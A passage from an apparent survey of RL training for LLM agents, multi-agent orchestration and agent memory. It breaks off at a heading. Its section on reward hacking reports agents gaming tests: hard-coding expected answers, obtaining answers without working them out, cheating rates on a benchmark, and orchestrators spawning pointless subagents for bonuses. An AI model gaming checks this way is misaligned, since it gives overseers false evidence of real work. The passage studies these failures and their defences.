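Zhu and colleagues found that the trained version was no better at choosing ordinary single actions. From identical starting points, it made the better choice in 46.8% of programming cases and 42.8% of FrozenLake cases. Training helped after errors and late in a task, so the agent needed enough steps to benefit. With the full ten steps, training raised the share of programming problems solved in at least one of eight attempts from 48.3% to 59.0%, but with about a quarter of the steps, it lowered the share from 34.0% to 29.2%.

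Trying something, seeing it fail and fixing it works well when the agent can restore the files. It is riskier when the agent sends payments, because its first action may be final. Zhu and colleagues fixed much of the problem by varying the step limit during training, which raised the two scores to 61.2% and 38.1%. But they still rewarded the agent for the final result, with no extra penalty for a mistake it could undo in time.

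### Why software and mathematics moved first

A program can run a test suite in minutes and get a clear result. In mathematics, it can compare an answer with the known one or use a proof assistant to check every step. Reid and colleagues therefore regard software as something of an exception. They name law and long-range planning as areas where agents struggle because the results are harder to check.

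Judging a contract takes a qualified lawyer. If a lawyer spent one hour on each of the nearly 14,000 attempts in the Kimi experiment, the grading would take about seven years of full-time work. Long-term plans are even harder to judge. The outcome of a ten-year plan is known only after ten years, and only for the plan that somebody carried out, so there is no group of eight to compare. A mistake in the first year also affects everything that follows. Scientific research shares some of these problems, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes the rewards in research as harder to verify than the tasks themselves.

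Researchers are trying to make more kinds of work checkable. *Tev* (2026) creates each task by introducing errors into a set of related files whose correct contents are known. Comparing the agent's work with the original files gives an exact check, including credit for partial progress. This method produced 1,170 tasks in seven professional domains, and training on them also improved results on separate command-line tests. It suits work with a right answer, such as reconciling records, but it is hard to see how it could check whether a contract clause is wise.

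Habits learned in one area may help in another. Mehta and colleagues report that earlier training on office tasks, with no programming, raised a model's score on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. An agent that learned to reread its instructions and check its work while training on code might likewise benefit from those habits in legal work, though they would not improve its legal judgement.

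### New ability, or better use of old ability?

Researchers disagree about whether this training adds new abilities or mainly brings out those the model gained in pretraining. They usually test this by giving the starting model many tries at each problem. If the starting model solves a problem once in 64 tries and the trained model solves it nearly every time, the training has made an existing ability more reliable. If only the trained model ever solves it, the ability may be new.

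Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, gives the best recent evidence for the sceptical view. It builds on work from 2025 by Yue and colleagues, who found that with hundreds of tries the starting models solved more problems than the trained ones. Yang compared 20 trained models with their starting models on mathematics and physics, and split each gain into three parts:

- finishing, or giving an answer before reaching the length limit;
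- reliability, or being right more often once finished;
- reach, or solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries, minus the reverse.

Nearly all the improvement was in finishing and reliability, and reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and 3.5% of these apparent new abilities were confirmed. This is strong evidence about problems that a model answers in one go, but none of these models used tools.

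*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that could search. Some of its questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 tries at each of 100 such questions, the trained agent solved 81 and the starting model solved 77. The trained agent solved five questions that the starting model had failed, but failed one that the starting model had solved. On mathematics without tools, both solved 84 out of 100, which fits the sceptical view.

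Five questions are too few to rule out chance, since a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time if training made no difference. Failing 64 times also does not prove that a model cannot answer a question. A model with a 1% chance per try would fail all 64 about half the time. In the same experiment, training by imitation on the same 200 problems reduced the total from 77 to 73, so the training method seems to matter as well as the examples.

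Studies of the models' internals have not settled the question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed a model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. Both findings could be right, since the two papers measured different things.

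The two views are also closer for long tasks than they first appear. Zhu and colleagues found that the trained model's individual actions were fairly typical of the starting model, but the starting model was very unlikely to produce its complete sequences of actions. A model can be capable of every decision in a long task and still almost never finish it. If a task needs 20 correct decisions in a row, a model that makes each one correctly half the time will succeed about once in a million attempts, while one that does so 90% of the time will succeed in about 12% of attempts.

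An agent that works alone and gets one attempt depends mostly on this kind of reliability. The dispute matters more for predicting future progress, because if training only brings out existing abilities, further gains will eventually require better pretraining. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests a compromise in which training sharpens what a model can already do and may add new behaviour near the edge of its ability. This fits the evidence reasonably well, although the evidence for new abilities is still weaker than the evidence for sharpening.

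### What the reward cannot distinguish

An engineer can look up a BDI agent's desires in a data structure, but people have to infer a trained language model's goal from its behaviour because it has no such list. If the billing agent is rewarded whenever the tests pass, it can earn the reward by repairing the double charge or by any trick that passes the tests and leaves the fault in place. As long as the agent only produces real repairs, nobody can tell from its record whether it has learned to repair faults or just to pass tests.

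Tests sometimes accept wrong repairs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 873 attempts that had passed their tests, taken from the data used to train an open coding agent. A language model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong. Other model reviews gave figures between 6.4% and 10.5%, and no person checked the labels. Some of the wrong repairs worked only for the cases in the tests.

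Training on such a check can produce reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. If a task is so hard that seven honest attempts fail, while the eighth recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers, the advantage formula gives the trick +2.65 and each honest attempt −0.38. The model becomes more likely to cheat and less likely to repeat the honest work, even if some of that work was nearly right. Hard tasks are especially risky because few honest attempts also earn a high score. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that on hard problems, leading coding models tend to obtain the answer instead of working it out.

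*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two models with the same pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples, cheated in 0.6% of test runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned through reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9%. The rest of their later training also differed, so the gap may not be due to reinforcement learning alone. A high rate is not inevitable, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 0% on the same tasks.

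Trainers can make cheating less rewarding. Ma and colleagues score an attempt lower than no submission if it assumes what it was supposed to prove. Du and colleagues hide a project's past changes and restrict network access after seeing agents use shortcuts to get grading information. Teaching the model good values beforehand seems less dependable. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), models trained this way still learned to cheat when flawed coding tasks rewarded it.

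Thaman also tried securing the test environment, for instance by putting the grader's files out of the agent's reach. This cut cheating by 88% without reducing the number of tasks solved. But in that environment, an agent that works honestly only because it can't find the answers looks the same as one that would have ignored them.

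## Can agents learn to divide work among themselves?

When Carlini's sixteen copies of Claude all hit the same compiler bug, a person had to split the job so that they could work on different parts. An orchestrator can make this kind of decision, but good rules for it are hard to write in advance. Several teams now train an orchestrator with reinforcement learning so that it can improve with practice, unlike the contract net, whose rules are fixed.

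### One result for the whole group

Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, lists five decisions for an orchestrator to learn: when to start a subagent, which agent to give each task, how the agents should communicate, how to combine their results, and when to stop. In the billing migration, the orchestrator could give each subagent one folder, or keep files together if they depend on each other. It could send routine files to a cheaper model. After collecting the results, it has to judge whether another round of repairs is worth running. Zhang reviewed 84 works up to May 2026 and found none with an explicit method for training the decision to stop. Some systems train it indirectly, by making "finish" one of the actions the orchestrator can choose.

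However, the tests give only one result for the whole group. Suppose each of five subagents does its part correctly 80% of the time, and the program works only if all five parts are correct. The group then succeeds in 33% of attempts. Even when a subagent does its part correctly, the group fails 59% of the time because at least one of the other four makes a mistake. Correct work still gets a higher reward on average, but the signal is so noisy that training needs many more attempts to detect the difference. Training can also reinforce a subagent's poor work when the orchestrator repairs it.

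### How Moonshot trained an orchestrator

Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, avoided much of this problem by training only the orchestrator. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company's technical report, calls the method parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL). The subagents are earlier versions of the model that do not change during training, and the training system treats their replies like the output of any other tool. If a subagent fails, the orchestrator may learn to assign the work differently. To save computing power, Moonshot started with small subagents and later switched to larger ones.

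The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = r_perf + λ1·r_parallel + λ2·r_finish

- r_perf measures how well the whole group did the task.
- r_parallel is a bonus for starting subagents.
- r_finish is a bonus for the share of subtasks that the subagents complete.

The weights λ1 and λ2 set the size of the two bonuses.

The first bonus prevents what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself. For example, an untrained orchestrator might solve 40% of tasks alone but only 30% with subagents, because it splits the work badly. If only r_perf counted, training would make splitting rarer, and the orchestrator would never get enough practice to become good at it. A bonus of 0.2 for splitting would raise the average reward for splitting from 0.3 to 0.5, above the 0.4 for working alone.

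However, an orchestrator could also earn this bonus by starting dozens of subagents with nothing useful to do. Moonshot calls this form of reward hacking spurious parallelism. The second bonus discourages it by rewarding only completed subtasks, but an orchestrator could still collect both bonuses by handing out trivial subtasks that are sure to be completed. Moonshot therefore reduced both weights to zero over the course of training, so that eventually only the final result earned a reward.

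The choice of tasks also encouraged the model to split up the work. Many involved searching many sources, reading long documents or downloading large numbers of files, which a single agent would struggle to finish within the step limit. The prompts included no instruction to work in parallel.

### The slowest subagent sets the pace

Moonshot limited the orchestrator by critical steps, which measure how long a job takes when subagents work at the same time. Each stage counts the orchestrator's own steps plus those of its slowest subagent:

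critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + slowest subagent's steps)

An orchestrator might need 2 steps to assign the work and 3 to merge the results, while its three subagents need 10, 12 and 30 steps.

| Arrangement | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| One part after another | 2 + 10 + 12 + 30 + 3 = 57 | 57 |
| Three subagents in parallel | 57 | 2 + 30 + 3 = 35 |
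| The 30-step part split into two of 15 | 57 | 2 + 15 + 3 = 20 |

Splitting the 12-step part instead would have saved no time, because the 30-step part would still have finished last. An orchestrator can therefore reduce its critical steps only by finding and dividing the slowest part.

The table assumes that merging four results takes no longer than merging three. If merging takes one step per subagent, the last arrangement needs 21 critical steps. Dividing the 52 steps of subagent work as evenly as possible among seven subagents would reduce this to 2 + 8 + 7 = 17, since the slowest subagent would take 8 steps and merging would take 7. But 52 subagents with one step each would need 2 + 1 + 52 = 55, almost as many as a single agent needs.

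Critical steps also measure time, not computing cost. All three arrangements in the table take 57 steps in total, and whoever runs the agents pays for all of them. Two subagents could even duplicate each other's work without adding a critical step, as long as neither was the slowest.

### What the swarm gained

Moonshot calls the resulting group an agent swarm. The company compared the swarm with a single agent on BrowseComp (finding facts that are hard to locate on the web), WideSearch (collecting facts into large tables), and an internal set of tasks that suit parallel work.

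| Model and test | One agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| K2.5, BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| K2.5, BrowseComp, single agent clears its history when full | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| K2.5, WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| K2.5, Moonshot's internal tests | 41.6% | 58.3% |
| K2.6, BrowseComp, single agent clears its history when full | 83.2% | 86.3% |

The swarm beat an ordinary single agent by 17.8 points on BrowseComp, but by only 3.5 points when the single agent could discard its old history and continue. Most of the gain on this test therefore seems to come from not running out of context. Each subagent sends back only what the orchestrator needs, so the swarm is partly a way of managing context.

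The gain in speed is clearer. On WideSearch, the swarm reached the same scores 3 to 4.5 times faster than one agent, and it saved the most time at the highest scores. However, the comparisons did not hold the amount of computation equal. According to Kimi's announcement of K2.5, the orchestrator on BrowseComp could take up to 15 steps and each subagent up to 100.

K2.5 can direct up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps. K2.6, released in April 2026, raises these limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, according to Kimi's announcement. A run at both limits would average 15 steps per subagent for K2.5 and about 13 for K2.6, so the newer model can use more subagents but does not give each one more steps. In one example, K2.6 took a user's CV, started 100 subagents to match it with 100 jobs in California, and produced a customised CV for each job. The task is nearly ideal for parallel work because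 no application depends on any other. In a preview feature that lets people add their own agents to the group, K2.6 can reassign a task when an agent fails or stalls, much as a contract-net manager can announce a task again.

Moonshot has not published the starting values of λ1 and λ2 or how quickly it reduced them. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* confirms that K2.6 also uses PARL but gives no training details. Zhang treats the numbers of subagents and steps as company reports that nobody has independently reproduced. Accuracy and the number of parallel subagents rose together during K2.5's training, but this does not show that the extra subagents caused the increase in accuracy. Zhang also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic describe how their groups of agents run, but not whether they train models to coordinate them.

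### Comparing two splits of the same job

PARL still gives the orchestrator one result for a long series of decisions. If a migration fails, the orchestrator might have split the files badly at the start or merged them badly later.

*E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities by going back to a particular decision and trying an alternative. In the billing migration, the training system would keep everything up to the point where the orchestrator has read the program. One branch might then split the files by folder and another by which files depend on each other. Each branch runs to the end, several times if possible. If splitting by folder succeeds in one of four runs and splitting by dependency in three of four, the earlier history can't explain the difference because both branches share it, but luck still could because the later steps vary from run to run.

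Their reward accounts for this luck. It is the probability that a decision has a higher success rate than one that failed every time in the same number of runs, assuming all success rates are equally likely beforehand. One success in one run scores 0.83, while four in four scores 0.996 because the evidence is stronger. A decision that never succeeds scores 0.5. The training also rewards branches that use fewer resources than the alternatives, which discourages duplicated work that the critical-steps measure doesn't count. Across seven benchmarks, the trained orchestrator beat the strongest alternatives by 0.7 to 3.8 points. Its subagents stay fixed, as in PARL, so the method assigns credit only among the orchestrator's decisions, not among the agents.

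Small models can also be orchestrators. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to direct models several times its size. Unlike Moonshot, they publish their full reward formula. It includes a fixed bonus for averaging enough parallel calls per round, and it gives less credit to long or expensive attempts. Exceeding the required average doesn't increase the bonus, so the orchestrator gains nothing by starting ever more subagents.

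Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, focus on who should do each task. Their orchestrator cannot do the work itself and can only finish or create a subagent, choosing its instructions, background information, tools and model. Training the orchestrator to imitate good examples raised its score on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, by 11.5 percentage points. In a separate experiment, they left the orchestrator's model unchanged and repeatedly revised its instructions based on past results and costs. This added 3 points and cut the average cost by 18.5%, partly through better choices of model for the subagents.

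### Starting subagents is easier than using their results

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems of eight types. The orchestrators could not use tools or answer on their own, and all had the same choice of subagents, so their scores depend mostly on how well they managed the subagents.

GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 50.5 out of 100, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 43.5. The weakest model scored 25.2. Even GPT-5.4 scored only about 10 on tracing the cause of a system failure and on a treasure hunt that needed agents with different roles. A language model also graded each stage of the orchestrators' work, and it gave lower grades for combining the subagents' results than for splitting the task or assigning the parts.

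On SwarmBench, Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, as expected from its training. But it came ninth in average score, and Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with fewer subagents running. These results are weak evidence against PARL, because Kimi K2.5 worked with other companies' models as subagents and a different harness from Moonshot's. Still, they suggest that a tendency to run subagents in parallel does not guarantee good performance in a new setting.

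*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes coding agents that spent too much effort on investigation and review and too little on writing code. In one task, they had to rebuild a program that highlights text in log files. The main agent in Kimi Code, Moonshot's coding tool, started 17 subagents to investigate different parts of the program's behaviour but assigned none of them to write it. It waited for all 17 reports and was still planning the code when the run ended, so it passed 0 of 785 tests. Investigating in parallel could not save much time because one agent still had to do all the writing. On the same task, Claude Code's main agent did start writing, but it put so much effort into investigators and critics that its program was incomplete and would not build. This kind of imbalance accounted for about a fifth of all the problems in the study.

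### One agent or several on the same budget

If a group of agents uses five times as much computing as one agent, a better score may only show that more computing helps. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT (2025) tried to control for this by giving single agents and groups the same tools, instructions and total number of rounds. They tested nine models and four kinds of group: agents that never communicate, agents under an orchestrator, agents that discuss the task as peers, and a mixture of the last two. The table gives each single agent's average score and the range of changes relative to it across the four kinds of group.

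| Test | One agent | Change with a group |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

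The average change was −0.3%, but it varied enormously between tasks. Analysing a merger divides into parts that hardly depend on each other, so one agent can read the news, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, puts six blocks in a grid and crafts the wall. When a group of agents did this task, one was assigned to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between the agents used up part of the budget.

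Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks, because there is less left to gain. The general idea is reasonable, but the exact figure deserves little weight because they calculate it from two estimated effects, one of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their results also include exceptions. Agents working as peers did better than a single agent on Workbench, even though the single agent already scored 62.9%. On Terminal-Bench, a single agent scored only 34.4%, yet adding an orchestrator made results 19% worse. The tests of software repairs and command-line tasks used only 20 problems each.

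They also report that groups without communication amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for groups with an orchestrator. These figures estimate how much extra work the agents' mistakes cause. The share of tasks that fail rises much less, to about 1.1–1.3 times that of a single agent.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a follow-up study, questions how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues matched the average number of reasoning tokens and the maximum number of rounds, but describe no hard limit on tokens per attempt. Single agents took 7.2 turns on average, while groups with an orchestrator took 27.7. The follow-up sets a fixed token limit for the whole group, including messages between agents. If the looser budgets in the original study favoured either side, they probably favoured the groups, which makes the groups' losses in Minecraft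 more convincing than their gains in finance.

### 45 agents look for software flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a group of agents that divided its work without an orchestrator. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs. Each had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular sections of the code.

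With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the results were:

| | Flaws found | Tokens used | Tokens per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agents | 266 | 27 million | about 100,000 |
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | about 310,000 |

Within the core folders, where the independent agents had to search, Anthropic judged the coordinating and independent agents comparable in tokens per flaw. The coordinating agents appear to be about three times as efficient overall, but they could search anywhere, and they found about half of their flaws outside those folders. Their advantage may therefore come from the freedom to search where flaws were easier to find. To separate the effect of this freedom from that of communication, the experiment would need a third group with the same freedom but no forum.

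The agents divided the work in some useful ways, building their own tools and coming to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects this to beat uncoordinated searching in future, which is plausible but goes beyond the result. The coordinating agents found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. The model also mattered a great deal, as a coordinating group that used Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

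Searching for flaws is forgiving because one agent's failure doesn't prevent another from succeeding. Anthropic's second experiment removed this advantage.

### Eighty agents build one game

Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. In this task, one agent's combat system might depend on another's characters and a third's map. The agents again had a forum, and also a shared store for their code. To add to the game, an agent opened a pull request, a set of proposed changes that has to be merged into the main version.

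Anthropic measured the fraction of pull requests that the agents merged, and how much they worked on each other's files. If an agent wrote 30 lines of a 100-line file and other agents wrote the rest, its code-sharing score for that file is 0.7. Anthropic averaged this score over each agent's files, giving more weight to files in which the agent had written more of the code.

| Models | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
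|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large groups | Agents changed the same files, but often in conflicting ways |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Very low, since agents mostly kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

In the groups of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but much of this work never made it into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by hardly working together. That can be a sensible way to divide a project, but it leaves no agent to fix problems that run across several files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked together and had a high merge rate.

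Anthropic tried letting the agents form their own teams, giving them set roles such as programmer or play-tester, and putting one agent in charge as chief executive, but these instructions made little difference. The newer models' better coordination therefore seems to come mostly from the models themselves, though the experiment doesn't show which part of their training was responsible. A high merge rate shows that the agents' changes fitted together, but it doesn't measure the quality of the game. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace too fast for human players.

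Identical agents also tend to make identical choices, which makes it harder for them to divide work. In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them each created a separate line of work with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". An orchestrator can prevent this by giving each agent a different task. Without one, agents have to find out what the others are doing before they start.

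### When is another agent worth adding?

Extra agents help most when a job has large, independent parts whose results are easy to combine. Financial research and wide web searches fit this description. So does a job that would overflow one agent's context window, although clearing the history can bring much of the same benefit with less computation.

Adding an agent barely speeds up the work if the part it takes on was never the slowest, and barely improves quality if a single agent already does the job well. It hurts performance when each step depends on the one before, as in Minecraft, or when agents make conflicting changes faster than they can merge them. These limits depend partly on the model, since Sonnet 5 coordinated groups that earlier models could not.

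The best number of agents also depends on whether the priority is saving time or money. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested groups of different sizes building web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total token use kept rising as the group grew. Eight agents may therefore suit a company that wants its application quickly, while one that mainly wants to save money might use fewer.

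Many jobs have some parts that split well and others that don't. In the billing migration, five subagents can translate 300 files at the same time, but if each chooses its own replacement for the date library, someone will have to reconcile five versions later. A good orchestrator would choose the library before handing out the files. For a small repair, it would start no subagents. PARL allows an orchestrator to learn this because the bonus for splitting work is gone by the end of training.

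## What does shared knowledge let a group of agents do?

To divide the billing migration well, an orchestrator needs information that may not be in the files it hands out. Suppose refunds.py handles card numbers, and the company requires a security review for any file that does. An agent that knows only one of these facts has to ask a developer whether it can release its new version of the file, and if it keeps the answer only in its context window, it will have to ask again next week. An agent that can look up both can request the review itself.

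Each agent in a group knows something different. One subagent has read refunds.py and found the card numbers, while another has read the security policy. Neither can work out that refunds.py needs a review until one of them shares what it has read, and neither knows what the other is missing.

### One fact and one rule, stored five ways

An ontology is a formal description of a subject, covering the kinds of things in it, how they can be related and the rules that apply to them. In logical notation, the example becomes:

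- HandlesCards(refunds.py)
- For every file x, HandlesCards(x) → NeedsReview(x)

A reasoning program can derive NeedsReview(refunds.py) from these two lines, and the same rule covers every other file.

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, such as refunds.py → handles → card numbers → require → security review. An agent can follow these links to infer that the file needs a security review. The chain breaks if one agent writes "card numbers" and another writes "payment details", unless something links the two names.

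Vector search works on ordinary text. A model converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way and returns the passages whose lists are closest, usually by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

If each list had only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) would have a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96 to a passage at (4, 3), and 0 to one at (4, −3). Feeding the retrieved passages to a language model is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

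An agent that asks what it must do before releasing refunds.py will probably find the passage about that file. But the review rule mentions card numbers, not refunds, so it could rank below a passage about how long refunds take. Sifakis (2026) points out in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that a passage can be related to a question without containing the answer. Graphs are more precise, but they require a precise query, so the agent must already have some idea of what matters.

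Plain notes avoid the search if they are short enough for the agent to read in full. A written procedure turns the rule into instructions: "Before releasing a file, search it for card numbers. If you find any, request a security review and wait." Nobody has to store the fact about refunds.py, because the agent finds it again each time. The procedure still works if a developer later adds card numbers to another file.

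| Form | Who writes it | What an agent can infer | How people or programs find errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontology | Usually specialists | Anything the rules imply | A program detects contradictions, but not a false fact that contradicts nothing |
| Knowledge graph | People, or a model that extracts links from text | Whatever the links connect | Somebody checks the links behind an answer |
| Text found by vector search | Anyone, since existing documents will do | Whatever a language model concludes from the passages it gets | Somebody checks the passages, though it is hard to tell why the search chose them |
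| Plain notes | People and agents | Whatever a language model concludes from the notes | Somebody rereads them, or work based on them fails |
| Written procedure | People, or a model that condenses past attempts | What to do in the cases it covers | A step fails, or somebody notices a missing case |

In *Harness the Memory*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eleven kinds of memory while keeping the rest of the agent the same. The table gives some of their results for the model Qwen3-32B, as scores out of 100. "Distilled strategies" are short lessons that a model writes after reviewing past attempts, so they are similar to written procedures.

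| Test | No memory | Keyword search | Vector search | Graph | Distilled strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo (questions about long conversations) | – | 48.7 | 58.2 | 68.3 | – |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 22.4 | 21.6 | 27.6 | 23.1 | 32.1 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | 17.6 | 19.6 | 18.2 | 16.2 | 17.6 |

The graph answered questions about conversations best, but took 29 seconds per question, compared with under 3 for vector search. Putting the whole conversation in the prompt scored 66.9, nearly as high as the graph. On household tasks, distilled strategies clearly beat keyword search, but their lead over using no memory could be due to chance. They helped much less with the other two models, adding 1.8 and 0.7 points.

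Retrieving more text improved performance on the conversations but reduced it on the household tasks, where going from one retrieved strategy to five lowered performance by about seven points. Huang and colleagues suggest that the extra text draws the model's attention away from the current situation. This does no harm when the answer is in the retrieved text, but a household agent mostly needs to attend to the room it is in and the actions available to it.

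### When the context window fills up

An agent that has read 80 of the 300 billing files has to make room in its context window for the rest. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers who use Claude, compares three methods. The harness can replace the history with a summary, as Codex does. It can also delete old tool results, such as the text of files the agent has finished with, which is safe as long as the agent can open them again. Or the agent can write what it needs to a memory file outside the context window and read it later, even in a different session. Once there are too many notes to read in full, the agent also needs retrieval.

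Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (September 2025) reports results for two of these methods on the company's own search tasks. Deleting old tool results improved performance by 29%, and adding memory files raised the improvement to 39%. If these are relative gains, performance with both methods was only about 8% higher than with deletion alone. In a separate test with 100 turns of web searching, deletion cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have filled the context window.

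An agent also has to consult its notes at the right moment. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) gives this job to a second agent, which records facts about the user, tool results and unfinished goals, and decides when to remind the first agent. Showing the first agent every note at every step sometimes worked about as well, but less consistently. Advice from an agent with no stored notes was unreliable.

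### Adding and removing memory

Researchers can measure what memory contributes by removing it from a working agent. In *HyMem* (2026), removing an agent's memory management reduced the share of tasks it solved from 63% to 54% on the web-research test BrowseComp-Plus, and from 32% to 13.4% on GAIA. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026) tested agents that operate phone apps. When one of them lost the tips and shortcuts it had saved from earlier sessions, the share of tasks it solved within three tries fell from 45% to 25%. When its short-term memory was also removed, it was essentially unusable.

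These losses probably overstate how much memory helps in general, because the designers built the rest of each agent to rely on it. Some of the samples are also small. The phone test had 40 tasks, so the drop was from 18 tasks to 10. In *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an agent won three of ten games without written strategic skills and six of ten with them. If the skills made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time.

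*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead adds memory to an ordinary agent and tests it on a series of linked sessions, such as buying a camera and then a lens that fits it. On tasks where each new session adds conditions to a web search, GPT-5-mini solved 6% with its full history in the prompt and 28% with a keyword search over that history. The histories could exceed 120,000 tokens, too much for the model to use well at once.

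On shopping tasks, though, the agent did better with the full history, completing 58% of the individual purchases, compared with an average of 41% with five dedicated memory systems. The dedicated systems often shorten or rearrange the history, which can remove details the agent needs, such as the one that determines whether a lens fits. More structure did not help on average either. Over all the tasks, vector search on plain text succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 17% for a graph-based search and 12% for a graph-based memory system. No method completed any of the group travel plans.

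Another reason memory sometimes adds little is that agents can often recover the facts they need from their surroundings (*MemGym*, 2026). A coding agent that forgets which date library refunds.py uses can reopen the file. But the code may not show why the developers rejected another library, so a memory file is usually better used for recording decisions and the reasons for them.

The right level of detail depends on the task. *HiMem* (2026) found that removing detailed records of past conversations hurt more than removing condensed notes, especially on questions that combined several events or depended on their order. Questions about what happened need those details. Distilled strategies succeeded on household tasks, perhaps because an agent choosing its next action needs only the lesson. Keeping both can also reduce token use. In *Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (2026), agents had separate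 workspace and global memories, and removing either increased the tokens they used to store and retrieve information.

### From the blackboard to the shared forum

Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition program from Carnegie Mellon University, introduced a way for specialised programs to combine their knowledge. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) calls these programs knowledge sources. One divides sound into phonetic segments, another recognises words and another assembles phrases. They communicate only through a shared database called the blackboard.

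Suppose Hearsay-II can't distinguish "till" from "tell" in a recording, or "rings" from "brings" later on. The word recogniser writes all four words on the blackboard as hypotheses, each with its position in the recording and a credibility rating. Every knowledge source has a condition for running. The new words meet the condition for the phrase program, which tries possible combinations, such as "tell Bob brings". A word becomes more credible if it fits well with its neighbours and the sound. The word recogniser doesn't depend on the phrase program, so engineers can add or replace a source without changing the others. The system correctly interpreted 90% of test sentences with a vocabulary of 1,000 words.

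*LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) revived the idea for language models. In this system, a main agent must answer a question using a large, disorganised collection of data files. Each helper agent studies one group of files in advance. The main agent then posts a request on the blackboard, and each helper decides whether it can contribute. Those that can reply with the relevant files and instructions for using them.

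This method resembles the contract net, but the helpers don't bid for tasks and the main agent doesn't award them. Unlike an orchestrator, the main agent doesn't need to know which helper has which files. The helpers also can't see each other's replies, which keeps one helper's mistake from influencing the rest. Across three benchmarks, the method solved 13% to 57% more problems, in relative terms, than the best alternative.

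*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes a system that removes the agents' private memories so that they all work from the same messages. One agent looks for contradictions and has the agents involved discuss them, while another maintains the quality of the messages. Sharing messages makes disagreements easier to notice, but it also exposes every agent to the same errors.

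Groups of agents now often share knowledge through a code repository, a forum like the one Anthropic's flaw-finding agents used, or both. A repository records every change and flags conflicting edits, but it can't detect when two claims in prose contradict each other. A forum is better for explanations and warnings, but a post has no credibility rating unless somebody adds one, unlike a hypothesis in Hearsay-II.

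### Finding tools and other agents

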